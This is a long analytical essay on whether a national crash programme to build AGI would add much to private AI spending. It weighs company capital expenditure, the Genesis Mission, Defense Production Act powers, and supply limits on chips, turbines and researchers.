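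LeCun accepts that language models are useful. He told Wired in 2026 that they were becoming really good at writing code, as The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports, and in a speech that February he called them strong in mathematics and law. In the same speech, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, he insisted that systems which act on their own need to predict the consequences of their actions, and that language models cannot do this. The coding agents now in everyday use seem to contradict him. They write a program, run it, read the errors and try again, and at least within software they anticipate and correct the effects of their actions well enough to finish real work.

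LeCun's concession about code also leaves room for the optimists' argument. Aschenbrenner's route to AGI begins with automating AI research, which is mostly programming, mathematics and experiments on computers. A model that is good at these but can't load a dishwasher might still help discover how to build a system that can. So even if LeCun is right that language models will never reach human level in everything, a country could still get to AGI through them.

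The two sides also disagree less about money than they seem to. LeCun objects specifically to scaling up language models. Learning from video also takes a great deal of computing power, and his start-up has raised $1.03 billion. A state that believed him would still have plenty to spend on, but it would fund several lines of research before committing most of its budget to one.

### Levin and Maas's signs in 2026

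Levin and Maas proposed six rough signs that a field is close to its runway. The signs include a list of sub-problems whose separate solutions would add up to AGI, and a goal as clear as landing a man on the Moon. In 2026 there are several such lists. LeCun's includes understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, and the ability to plan. Aschenbrenner's consists largely of compute, algorithmic progress, and unhobbling. The goal has not become clearer, since definitions of AGI still differ and LeCun rejects the idea of general intelligence even in people.

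They also looked for a known production function that would let a state decide how much to spend on hardware, algorithms and data. Scaling laws provide only part of this, because they predict a model's errors, not which jobs it will be able to do.

The clearest change since 2020 is in capital intensity, meaning how far progress depends on things that money can buy in any quantity. Levin and Maas noted that the computing for GPT-3's training run cost about $12 million, less than the missiles and pilot's helmet for one F-35 fighter. American investment in AI is now hundreds of billions of dollars a year. But companies still compete for a few individuals. In 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI in a deal that brought Scale's chief executive and several of his colleagues to Meta.

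A project is also less likely to fail if researchers can try several approaches to the same obstacle at once. World models are an alternative to language models, and LeCun has raised $1.03 billion to develop them, but that is less than one five-hundredth of what Goldman Sachs expects the United States to invest in AI in 2026. He has described the teams Meta hired for its superintelligence work as entirely focused on language models. If he is right to favor world models, the industry has invested too little in them. A government could fix this weakness quite cheaply, since funding ten more ventures of that size would cost about $10 billion.

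A team that learns within minutes whether an idea works can try far more ideas. Programmers and mathematicians now get such quick feedback because a computer can run a program or check a formal proof almost at once. Feedback is much slower for the largest training runs, which take months, and for abilities such as managing a long project or working with physical objects. If faster feedback leads to faster progress, AI will keep improving fastest in the subjects where it is already strongest, but meeting a demanding definition of AGI will also require the abilities for which feedback is slow.

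The last sign is how people with inside knowledge behave. Levin and Maas thought that if AGI were within reach, wealthy companies would be investing far more than they were in 2020. Those companies now are investing far more, which by the same reasoning is evidence that the problem's surface area has grown. Laboratories with no productive use for extra money would have trouble explaining how they spend it.

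Companies' spending on AI is not evidence that more money would lead all the way to AGI. A data centre that serves paying customers can be a good investment even if AI never gets much better. Some companies may be spending because they fear falling behind, or because their rivals seem to know something. Others may sincerely believe in what they are funding and still be wrong, as the Japanese ministry and DARPA were.

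On balance, the field looks much readier for a massive national effort than it did in 2020. But the evidence that AI can absorb a huge budget has strengthened more than the evidence that anyone knows how to divide it. A state could spend on the scale of the Manhattan Project today without much waste in the first year or two, and still not know whether it was paying for the last stage of the work or an early one.

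### How a state could misjudge its position

A government has to ask experts whether the problem is understood well enough for money to solve it, and experts with a plan are easier to fund. Robert Kahn, who conceived DARPA's programme, thought research too unpredictable for a detailed schedule. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, insisted on naming military products and dates because Congress would not otherwise pay. Roland and Shiman, who describe how Cooper's version won the money, observe that anyone who wants $1 billion from Congress "has to promise a lot".

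It is also easy to mistake partial success for a sign that a method will keep advancing. When DARPA made its plans, expert systems had just begun to produce results that companies would pay for, and it seemed natural to expect more. Language models are vastly more capable and general than expert systems were, so the comparison is limited. But revenue from today's products doesn't prove that the same method will reach every cognitive skill.

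Governments can also take each other's mistakes as evidence. Japan's announcement helped persuade Congress to fund DARPA's programme, and Warren writes in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* that it also prompted Britain's Alvey programme. None of these governments had independent proof that thinking machines were near, but each new programme made the others look more reasonable. Anyone in 1984 who judged how near such machines were by what key actors did would have counted these programmes as separate pieces of evidence, although they were largely not independent.

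States also do not reliably learn from such errors. By the late 1980s DARPA's managers could see that they would not achieve machine intelligence, so they redirected the work towards high-performance computing. Congress never demanded to know what had happened to the original goal.

Levin and Maas accept that many states may sprint too early, but argue that even if nine attempts in ten are premature, the one that succeeds makes the possibility worth taking seriously. That is a good reason for other countries to keep watch, but it offers little help to a country whose own attempt is premature. A premature effort on the scale of total war could also delay AGI. McCarthy complained in 1983 that the hope of quick applications had already drawn too many students away from basic research, and noted that Apollo's managers had ruthlessly cut everything outside their plan. If a country did the same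 with AI and put all its researchers to work on the wrong method, nobody would be left to look for the right one.

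## The view that a state drive would add little to what companies already spend

By 2026, companies had already concluded that AI was ready for huge budgets, which leaves less for a state to add. No company was going to build an atomic bomb or fly to the Moon at its own expense, so nearly everything the Manhattan Project and Apollo achieved was the state's doing. AI, by contrast, has paying customers, and investors fund it in the hope of profit, so a state drive might change little despite spending a great deal.

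Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, invested about $410 billion in 2025. After their first results of 2026, the Financial Times put their plans for the year at about $725 billion. By late October, their own forecasts totalled between $720 billion and $740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which counted over $210 billion in the third quarter alone. A programme that took the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project would spend about $130 billion in its peak year. Berg and Ho's $244 billion a year is about a third of what the four companies plan to invest in 2026.

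Company spending is still rising. Bank of America estimates that capital spending by the largest cloud companies could reach $1.163 trillion in 2027, as LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports. SpaceX, which is not one of the four, plans to spend $278 billion in 2027 on its Colossus data centres in Tennessee, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. That is more than the annual budget that Berg and Ho assigned to a whole country.

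### What the companies are buying

Much of this money has little to do with AGI. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet are adding capacity to rent to cloud customers, and Meta needs computers for its social networks as well as its models, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). The totals also include buildings, power lines and cooling, and some of the sites are abroad. Goldman Sachs' narrower figure of $581 billion is a fairer comparison, and it is still more than twice Berg and Ho's figure.

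Sales show that much of the capacity serves customers. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Google's cloud revenue more than doubled to $30.7 billion and Amazon's rose 39 per cent to $46 billion. The companies' spending totals do not separate serving customers from developing new models. If a third of the four companies' spending went to development, that amount would equal the full cost of Berg and Ho's project.

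But the companies do not pool what they buy. Amazon expects to invest $220 billion in 2026, more than any of the others. A national project with $244 billion would therefore be roughly as large as the biggest private programme, whereas the Manhattan Project was far larger than its rivals.

### The build-out as a natural experiment

Companies have already tested part of the thought experiment by raising their spending very quickly. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four invested about $250 billion in 2024, so their spending has nearly tripled in two years. If money were the main limit on AI progress, it should have sped up.

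On one broad measure, AI progress has not sped up as spending has grown. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year between April 2024 and the end of 2025. A later Epoch AI estimate, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. The best score did rise about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, but that change came before most of the increase in spending.

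This is weaker evidence against the value of more spending than it looks, partly because spending takes time to produce models. A company has to build a data centre, install the chips and run experiments before it can train a model and release it. Microsoft recently cut its forecast for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. The best models of September 2026 probably owe more to the hardware budgets of 2024 and 2025 than to the $730 billion for 2026, whose effects may not show until 2027 or later.

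The scale of the index is also arbitrary. Nobody knows whether going from 150 to 165 points is as large an advance as going from 125 to 140. The later gain might be the one that lets a model finish a week's work unaided. Progress in the abilities that AGI requires could therefore be speeding up while the index rises a steady 15 points a year, or slowing down if the benchmarks test skills that matter less.

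The extra money may also be what kept progress from slowing down. Suppose, roughly as Aschenbrenner did, that more compute and better methods each add half an order of magnitude of effective compute a year, and that each full order of magnitude adds 15 points to the index. If companies had frozen their budgets, compute would have grown only as fast as chips became cheaper, at about 30 per cent a year:

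(log₁₀ 1.3 + 0.5) × 15 ≈ (0.11 + 0.5) × 15 ≈ 9 points a year

Progress would have been about 40 per cent slower. Even this estimate may be too optimistic, since researchers need compute to test better methods. So the companies' money could have mattered a great deal without visibly speeding up progress.

The same assumptions also show why a moderate state budget would add little. An extra $244 billion on top of $730 billion is an increase of a third. If it bought a third more compute, the gain would be:

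log₁₀ 1.33 × 15 ≈ 1.9 points

At the current rate that is six or seven weeks of progress. To get a full year ahead through spending alone, the country would need ten times as much compute. At today's prices this would cost about $7.3 trillion a year, nearly a quarter of American GDP, and no government has spent on that scale outside a major war. The calculation is crude because it counts all the companies' spending as AI development, and a state that put its chips into a single project would do better. Even so, when progress depends on multiplying compute, a fixed sum buys less progress as the baseline grows.

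### What Washington has done

The American government has not yet tested whether a state could do better. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which officials and journalists have compared to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to use AI for science. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes it as a national initiative to build the world's most powerful scientific platform. The department had chosen 297 projects by October 2026, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The latest and largest grants, totalling $159 million, went to 12 projects. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026) lists among them a simulation of a fusion machine, methods for extracting rare-earth elements, and tools for designing enzymes. None of this is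 an attempt to build AGI, though some of it might help indirectly by producing better chips or scientific data.

The sums are also small. After a year, about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and companies had promised another $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and similar help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*. At their third-quarter pace, the four companies spend $5 billion in a little over two days. The White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office for fiscal 2027, but both chambers rejected the request. A Senate draft instead capped Genesis work at about $468 million, which the companies spend in about five hours. Darío Gil, the mission's director, told FedScoop that it was "limited by funding".

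In October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general, so the name doesn't mean the force plans to build superintelligence. The force coordinates federal policy and has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* explains that it will not be a research laboratory.

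Its work so far fits that description. On 3 December members of the force met six technology companies, which agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place a month later, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The Justice Department has set up a related task force against fraud and foreign interference. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes the attorney general, Todd Blanche, promising that development would "continue to be powered by American innovators". The government's website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, says the country is in a race for super intelligence and intends to win it. It lists policies including Genesis, faster permits for data centres, technology exports and school competitions, but it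 lists no programme to build AGI.

A serious AGI project would be hard to keep secret. It would need many of the field's leading researchers and a large share of the world's advanced chips, and the companies that now have them would probably notice the loss of either. Secrecy is still conceivable, since Harry Truman did not know about the Manhattan Project while he was vice-president.

### Whether a national project would follow

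Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that such nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She accepts that the comparison is useful in one respect, which is that it draws attention to how much power one person can hold. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually help people harm millions. But governments do not release nuclear weapons to the public, whereas the harm from AI comes later, when other people misuse a product that anyone can get.

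Gibbons wants the government to have more time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI, and a crash programme would not give it that time. Merging the leading companies into one state project would also leave fewer people in charge of the most capable models, which would worsen the concentration of power that she thinks the analogy rightly highlights.

Military interest in a technology does not always lead to a national project. Armies rely on steel, explosives and computers, but no country needed a Manhattan Project to develop them. The internet grew out of military research, but universities did most of the early work, at modest cost and largely in the open. On this argument, governments will regulate AI, buy it and offer companies protection in return for a say in important decisions, without building it themselves.

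The best reply is that advanced AI has a bottleneck, as the atomic bomb did. Enriching uranium required huge plants that a government could control and rivals could not easily copy, and the largest AI models require vast numbers of advanced chips. Officials can take control of the chips if they see the danger early, but if they become alarmed only when AI can already do most jobs, too many companies may have the hardware and methods for a government takeover to achieve much.

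Past innovations give a rough estimate of how often the state ends up in charge. Bill Anderson-Samways collected 27.5 important innovations from between 1886 and 2023. The US government controlled about 7.7 of them, or 28 per cent, if control means making at least half of the important decisions about development and use. The counts include fractions because some innovations had several developers. The share was 35 per cent during wars and the Cold War and 19 per cent in peacetime. It was 38 per cent for projects that cost the equivalent of a billion dollars or more and 24 per cent for cheaper ones. Giving the expensive cases three times as much weight raises the overall figure only to 31 per cent.

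Critics have disputed the labels behind these figures. The aeroplane is labelled entirely private because the Wright brothers invented it, even though the big American manufacturers later worked for the government in the Second World War. The human genome is labelled as having no government control, although the US government started, largely funded and directed the Human Genome Project. If both counted as government projects, the share would rise from 28 to 35 per cent. The list also mixes broad fields such as nanotechnology with single experiments, and leaves out neural networks. One critic pointed out that under the rule used for the Wright brothers, AI could never count as a government technology, because its early inventors worked with little state involvement. The defence is that the labels are reasonable on average, but with fewer than 30 cases, a couple of disputed labels can change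 the result noticeably.

Even a perfect base rate would only show how likely the government is to control AGI, not whether government control brings AGI any sooner. A state could take over a leading company in the last month before the company builds AGI and have no effect on when it is built.

### What only a state can add

Companies can match a government's money more easily than anything else it could contribute, so the better case for a national drive rests on legal powers. The most important come from the Defense Production Act of 1950. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) writes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the Act lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts that are "necessary and appropriate to promote the national defense", and lets the president control how suppliers distribute essential goods. A government could use it to take so much computing power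 that nobody else could train a leading model, while the companies remained private in name. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a literal reading of the Act seems to allow this, but that experts dispute whether it would work in practice, especially without support from Congress or the courts.

Presidents have already stretched the law a long way. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that it has become a general-purpose tool for intervening in the economy. Trump invoked it for munitions in June 2026 (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*) and for oil in October. His reasons in the oil memo included tight financing, long lead times and permit delays (The Straits Times, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*). A future president could give much the same reasons for using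 it on data centres.

Officials may have discussed using the Act against NVIDIA, the most important chip company. The Washington Post reported that after Jensen Huang resigned as NVIDIA's chief executive in November 2026, Pentagon leaders considered threatening to make the company shift production to military projects unless it took him back, according to Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia*. A Pentagon official denied that the conversations took place, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*. If the Post's account is right, at least some senior officials believed the law gave them real power over who gets NVIDIA's chips.

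An order that puts the state first in the queue takes chips from other buyers and does not produce any more in the short run. This is useful mainly because the state can then put them all in one place. Berg and Ho expected a four- to fivefold gain from pooling, which amounts to a lead of about a year in compute. If better methods supply half of all progress, as in the calculation above, and pooling does not speed them up, the lead in capability is more like seven or eight months. This is still several times the lead that the extra $244 billion would buy, and the government could get it without much new hardware.

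A state can provide permits and security without taking over anything. In July 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up approvals for data centres (White House, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, 2025). The order helps private projects, so any time it saves is already part of the baseline. A national project could save additional time only by going further, for example by overriding local objections or building on military land.

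The case for state involvement is stronger for security. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND Corporation finding that, without official help, companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign government from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reports that in June 2026 Trump told national security agencies to protect leading models and the data centres that run them. Better security would not bring AGI sooner, and strict rules might delay it. But a country whose best model is stolen loses most of its lead, so protecting models could be worth more to a government than reaching AGI a few months earlier.

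### The price of a single project

Pooling and secrecy would also have drawbacks. Companies now compete to find methods that work, and a researcher whose idea one company rejects can take it to another. A single project would have one leadership and one budget. It could keep rival teams inside it, as the Manhattan Project did, but those teams would not have customers to tell them which product is better.

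Secrecy would probably slow research less than it did in the 1940s. Physicists then had to stop publishing work they had shared freely, whereas AI companies already keep many of their best methods to themselves. Most of the slowdown would come from separating people who now carry ideas between companies when they change jobs, and from excluding researchers who could not get a security clearance or did not want to work for the government.

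Merging the companies would bring a fairly small gain, which would be lost if lawsuits, relocations and background checks delayed the project by eight months. A government could avoid most of the delay by leaving the researchers where they are and giving one company priority for the nation's chips. This would bring much of the benefit of a merger, but the other companies would have little reason to keep investing.

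That loss of private money could exceed what the state put in. If a national project spent an extra $244 billion a year and companies cut their own investment by a third in response, total spending would stay the same. Taking chips away from paying customers would make such a cut more likely, because cloud sales help pay for new data centres.

A state could add far more if companies were running out of money. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than they took in, compared with a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua. The four largest spenders lost about $900 billion in market value after announcing their results. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion from investors, and Meta $95 billion. If investors stopped funding them, the companies would spend less, and even a government that only replaced the missing money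 would have a large effect. Replacing half of the four companies' spending would cost about $365 billion a year, nearly three times what the Manhattan Project cost as a share of GDP, and would only keep investment at its 2026 level.

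## How much of a nation's wealth can be turned into chips, power and skilled people

A state buying on this scale would drive prices up, so part of its budget would go to paying higher prices rather than buying more. Most of the calculations so far, including Berg and Ho's, leave this effect out. Its size depends on the supply elasticity, which is the percentage by which the quantity supplied rises when the price rises by 1 per cent.

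### What ten times the money buys

If the elasticity, e, is the same at every price, the quantity supplied, Q, depends on the price, p, and a constant, A:

Q = A × p^e

Spending is price times quantity:

p × Q = A × p^(1+e)

So when spending grows by a factor S, the price grows by S^(1/(1+e)), and the quantity by S^(e/(1+e)).

If the elasticity of supply is 0.5, a country that spends ten times as much gets about 2.2 times as much and pays about 4.6 times the old price for each unit. This is because quantity grows with spending raised to the power 0.5/1.5, or one-third, and the cube root of ten is about 2.2. If the elasticity is 2, the country gets about 4.6 times as much at about 2.2 times the old price.

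| Supply elasticity | Quantity bought with ten times the money | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 1.3 times | 7.5 times |
| 0.3 | 1.7 times | 5.9 times |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times | 4.6 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 4.6 times | 2.2 times |

Rearranging the formula gives the cost of buying ten times the quantity. At an elasticity of 2, the country would have to spend about 32 times as much. Starting from the four big companies' $730 billion, that is $23 trillion a year, or some 70 per cent of American GDP. At an elasticity of 0.5, it would have to spend a thousand times as much, which is several times the world's annual output. These are not forecasts, because elasticities don't stay constant over such large changes, but they show how quickly extra spending can stop buying much more.

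The price effect is also large for modest sums. The extra $244 billion a year would raise total spending by a third. At an elasticity of 0.5, the country would get only 10 per cent more hardware, at prices 21 per cent higher. If the companies keep their budgets unchanged, they would otherwise have bought nearly two-thirds of the hardware the state receives. Higher prices cut the gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index from 1.9 points to about 0.6, or roughly two weeks of progress.

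The elasticity is low at first and rises as suppliers have time to expand. In the first months, they can only sell their stock and run extra shifts. Within a year or two, they can add machines to existing factories. Building new factories takes several years, and training a new generation of engineers takes longer still.

### Paying researchers more

Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, applied this reasoning to scientists. If people are the only input, spending on research equals the number of researchers times their average wage. If that number can't change, doubling the budget just doubles the average wage. Romer calculated that spending another 1 per cent of American GDP on research, then about $100 billion, would require roughly 500,000 more workers at $200,000 each for pay and equipment, and he asked where they would come from.

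Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, estimated how much federal research spending ends up in pay by comparing it over time with scientists' wages in the Current Population Survey, the US government's regular household survey. Federal research spending grew by 11 per cent as a share of GDP during the defence build-up between 1980 and 1984. Romer reports Goolsbee's estimates that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2 per cent and aeronautical engineers' by 5 per cent. According to *Rerouting the pork barrel*, a column on the study, there was no such rise for mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, so a general boom in engineers' pay is an unlikely explanation for the increases.

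Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. Companies without government money also had to pay their scientists more, which displaced some private research. His results don't directly give an elasticity for AI researchers, because federal money was only part of what employers spent on physicists, and a rise of 11 per cent is far smaller than the one in the thought experiment.

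In *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction*, Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti (2025) directly estimate how much the supply of inventors to a field grows when the payoff there rises. They sorted American patent applications from 1970 to 2019, by more than seven million inventors, into 132 fields, and used share-price reactions to measure what each patent was worth. When the payoff in a field rose by 1 per cent, the supply of inventors rose by only 0.14 per cent within a year. This one-year response has weakened, from 0.17 per cent up to 1995 to 0.07 per cent since. Measured over ten years, the response is somewhat stronger, at 0.12 to 0.3 per cent. They point out that a biologist can't become a computer scientist in a year, but a biology undergraduate can switch in graduate school.

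At an elasticity of 0.14, ten times the payroll would bring in only a third more researchers, and at 0.3 it would bring in 70 per cent more. These estimates cover people who apply for patents, but many AI researchers publish papers or keep their methods secret instead. The estimates also vary widely between fields, from 2.27 for electronic circuitry to 0.016 for static stores, a class of computer memory. A few are negative, which suggests that the estimates for single fields are noisy.

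Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues also argue that established companies hire researchers partly to make the rest too expensive for newcomers. A state project would be a newcomer, and companies that expected it could raise pay before it hired anyone.

Immigration is the quickest way to get more skilled researchers. According to Romer, American universities awarded about 12,500 doctorates in natural science and engineering in 1986 and 19,000 in 1995. The number awarded to citizens rose from around 8,000 to 10,000, while the number awarded to non-citizens doubled from 4,500 to 9,000. A country that admits foreign researchers can therefore grow its workforce faster than its own schools allow. A secret project that requires security clearances would lose much of this advantage.

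Salaries made up most of the research spending in these studies, whereas AI companies spend far more on hardware than on salaries. A state could therefore pay scarce researchers several times as much and add little to what it already spends on chips, but the higher pay wouldn't get it many more researchers.

### The doubled health budget

The United States came close to testing a research surge when it doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of basic biological research, from about $14 billion a year in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. Supporters in Congress had proposed doubling it over ten years, but the administration chose five. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009), Freeman and Van Reenen studied the result as a warning for other fields.

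They found that the budget rose by 76 per cent after adjusting for consumer prices and by 66 per cent after adjusting for biomedical research prices, so research had become about 6 per cent more expensive relative to consumer goods. On its own, that small increase would suggest that supply was quite elastic.

But the number of scientists grew much less than the funding. The number of postdocs in biology, who have a doctorate but not yet a permanent post and do much of the laboratory work, rose by 18 per cent, and the number of senior faculty in the life sciences rose by 13 per cent. The number of the NIH's main grants to individual scientists rose by 19 per cent, from 6,266 in 1998 to 7,450 in 2003. Much of the new money must have gone into larger grants, other programmes, equipment and support staff. Foreign-born scientists accounted for much of the growth in postdocs, and about half of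 them had trained outside the United States.

Freeman and Van Reenen found no clear evidence that scientific output rose. The number of biomedical publications from American laboratories kept growing at a steady rate after 1999. Biology and medicine received a larger share of the basic research budget but did not produce a larger share of American scientific articles. They also cite a study by Jacob and Lefgren that compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with those who narrowly missed one. Winning made only a small difference to how much a scientist published, although it mattered more for younger scientists.

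None of this proves the money was wasted. Scientists who missed out on an NIH grant could apply to other funders, which would shrink the gap between them and the scientists who got one. Counting articles also ignores their quality, and nobody knows what would have happened to biomedical research without the doubling. Most scientists in the field believed the doubling had sped up discovery.

The effects of the slowdown that followed are clearer. The NIH budget grew by 3 per cent in 2004 and not at all in 2007, when it was worth 6.6 per cent less than in 2004. Experienced applicants' success rate in winning grants fell from 35 per cent in 2003 to 24 per cent in 2006. Young scientists who had trained during the boom found few permanent jobs.

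Freeman and Van Reenen blame part of this on speed. Building five laboratories at once probably causes more than five times the disruption of building one, and economists often assume that such disruption grows with the square of the change. On that assumption, adding 100 laboratories in one year causes 100², or 10,000, units of disruption, while adding ten a year for ten years causes 10 × 10², or 1,000. A crash programme as short as the Manhattan Project would also make all its purchases while supply was least elastic.

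### Chips and the machines behind them

An AI project has to buy most of its hardware from a handful of companies, including the chipmaker TSMC. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. At that pace, a factory it decided on today would not add to the chip supply until about 2031. Until then, TSMC could increase output from its existing lines or switch some capacity from phone and laptop chips to AI chips.

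AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it, and SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030. A state that secured every available processor could still have too little memory for them.

New chip factories need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them, and it delivers dozens a year. To build many more, it needs its suppliers to expand first, including Zeiss, the German company that makes the mirrors. A country could try to develop its own machines, as China is doing, but that is a research project with no certain completion date. Some of these expansions can happen at the same time, but a chip factory can't use a lithography machine until its mirrors have been made.

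### Power plants and electricians

The bottleneck in gas-fired power is easier to measure because turbine makers publish their order books. GE Vernova, one of the three large manufacturers, had 116 gigawatts (GW) under contract in July 2026 (Turbomachinery Magazine, *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW*, 2026) and 122 GW by October (Zonebourse, *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street*, 2026). The company planned to be producing 20 GW a year by the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate the October backlog would take about six years to fill. The training run that Berg and Ho describe would need about 18.5 GW, almost a full year's output.

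Turbomachinery Magazine gives GE Vernova's targets as 24 GW a year in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. In December 2026 GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, said new contracts cost 10 to 20 per cent more than at the end of 2025, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* (2026). For a price rise of that size, 20 per cent more output by 2028 implies a rough elasticity of supply between 1 and 2, and 50 per cent more by 2030 implies one between 2 and 4.

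Both ranges are probably too high, because prices had started rising earlier. GE Vernova (2026) told investors that customers who had reserved production slots by the end of 2025 were already paying 10 to 20 points more than those with firm orders. The queue also shows that prices are still too low to match demand to supply. But the pattern is as expected, with little extra output in the first year and a good deal more by the fourth.

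Other manufacturers are in the same position. Siemens Energy had no free slots until its 2028 financial year and called the market "supply-constrained rather than demand-constrained", according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026). In May 2025 S&P Global quoted an estimate that most manufacturers were giving lead times of five years or more, though one manufacturer put the typical wait at one to two years. Smaller turbines usually arrive sooner, so an urgent project could use many of them, at a higher fuel cost.

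The Defense Production Act could move a government up the queue for turbines, as it could for chips, but it would not increase the number of turbines made. Bloomberg Government's *GE Vernova and Trump Team in Talks on Making More Gas Turbines* (2026) reported frequent discussions about raising production. GE Vernova had already raised production several times in 16 months and still had no turbines left to sell before 2029.

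Turbines also need electrical equipment to connect them to the grid or directly to a data centre. Turbomachinery Magazine reports that GE Vernova's orders for data-centre electrical equipment passed $5 billion in the first half of 2026, more than twice the total for all of 2025. The credit insurer Coface estimates that overloaded energy infrastructure could delay $750 billion of American data-centre projects by 2030. The estimate is rough, comes from a company outside the power industry, and covers projects that might never have gone ahead anyway.

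Electricians have to wire all of this, and an American apprenticeship usually takes four to five years. But a qualified electrician can move from wiring an office block to wiring a data centre next week. The number of electricians working on AI can therefore grow much faster than the total number in the country, as long as other builders can do without them.

### Taking supplies from everyone else

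A state does not have to wait for new production if it can outbid other buyers. How well this works depends on how much of the market AI already takes. Call that share s, and let d be the percentage by which other buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 per cent. The elasticity that matters for AI is then:

(e + (1 − s) × d) / s

Suppose e is 0.2, meaning total supply is nearly fixed, and d is 0.5. The elasticity of supply that AI faces is then 6.5 if it uses a tenth of the supply, 1.6 if it uses a third, and only about 0.3 if it uses nine-tenths.

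Electricians and concrete are probably near the favourable end of this range. Gas turbines are in the middle. S&P Global reports that Siemens Energy expects the world to add 110 to 120 GW of gas turbines a year, with 70 to 80 GW of that meeting demand other than AI, which leaves roughly a third for AI. The most advanced AI processors are at the unfavourable end. Almost nobody buys them for anything but AI, so a national project could outbid only other AI developers for them.

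American data centres are already taking resources from other industries. *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (Axios, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists found gross margins on building data centres to be more than twice those on other construction, which draws workers and equipment away from other projects. Companies have also cut other technology spending to pay for AI. *Massive AI spending has a 'crowding out' effect* (Ma, 2025) reported economist Neil Dutta's warning that the boom could slow other sectors. The Goldman economists thought such claims exaggerated the damage. They estimated that AI borrowing had raised other companies' interest rates by only 0.05 percentage points and perhaps reduced their investment by $10 billion.

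Goldman's finding suggests that the United States could do somewhat more without much strain. But Goldman was describing AI investment of about 2 per cent of GDP, so the finding is weak evidence about a national effort ten times as large. The first electricians to move to AI projects are those other builders can most easily spare. Later ones would have to come from work on hospitals, housing and the power grid itself.

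### Why a car factory can't help much

Most workers lack the skills that an AI project is short of. Scientists and engineers in research made up only about 0.8 per cent of the American labour force from the late 1960s into the 1990s, according to Romer's figures. A government could order a nurse or a lorry driver to report to a chip factory, but teaching them to run the machines would take years. Factories are just as specialised. A press that stamps car doors can't print circuits on silicon or cast the heat-resistant blades of a gas turbine.

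The war economies of the 1940s could devote about half of national income or more to the war because their armed forces mostly needed things that factories already made or could soon be adapted to make. American car makers stopped producing civilian cars in early 1942 and switched to lorries, tanks and aircraft parts, which required many of the same metalworking skills. The United States built about 26,000 aircraft in 1941 and 96,000 in 1944. It also had spare workers, since about one in seven had been unemployed in 1940. Even so, Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and did not reach its target of roughly one aircraft an hour until 1944.

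America's experience with synthetic rubber suggests that war economies could do more than scale up existing industries. Japan cut off most of America's natural rubber supply in early 1942, and within about three years a nearly new industry was supplying most of the rubber the country needed. But chemists already knew how to make synthetic rubber, and oil and chemical companies had engineers who worked with similar processes.

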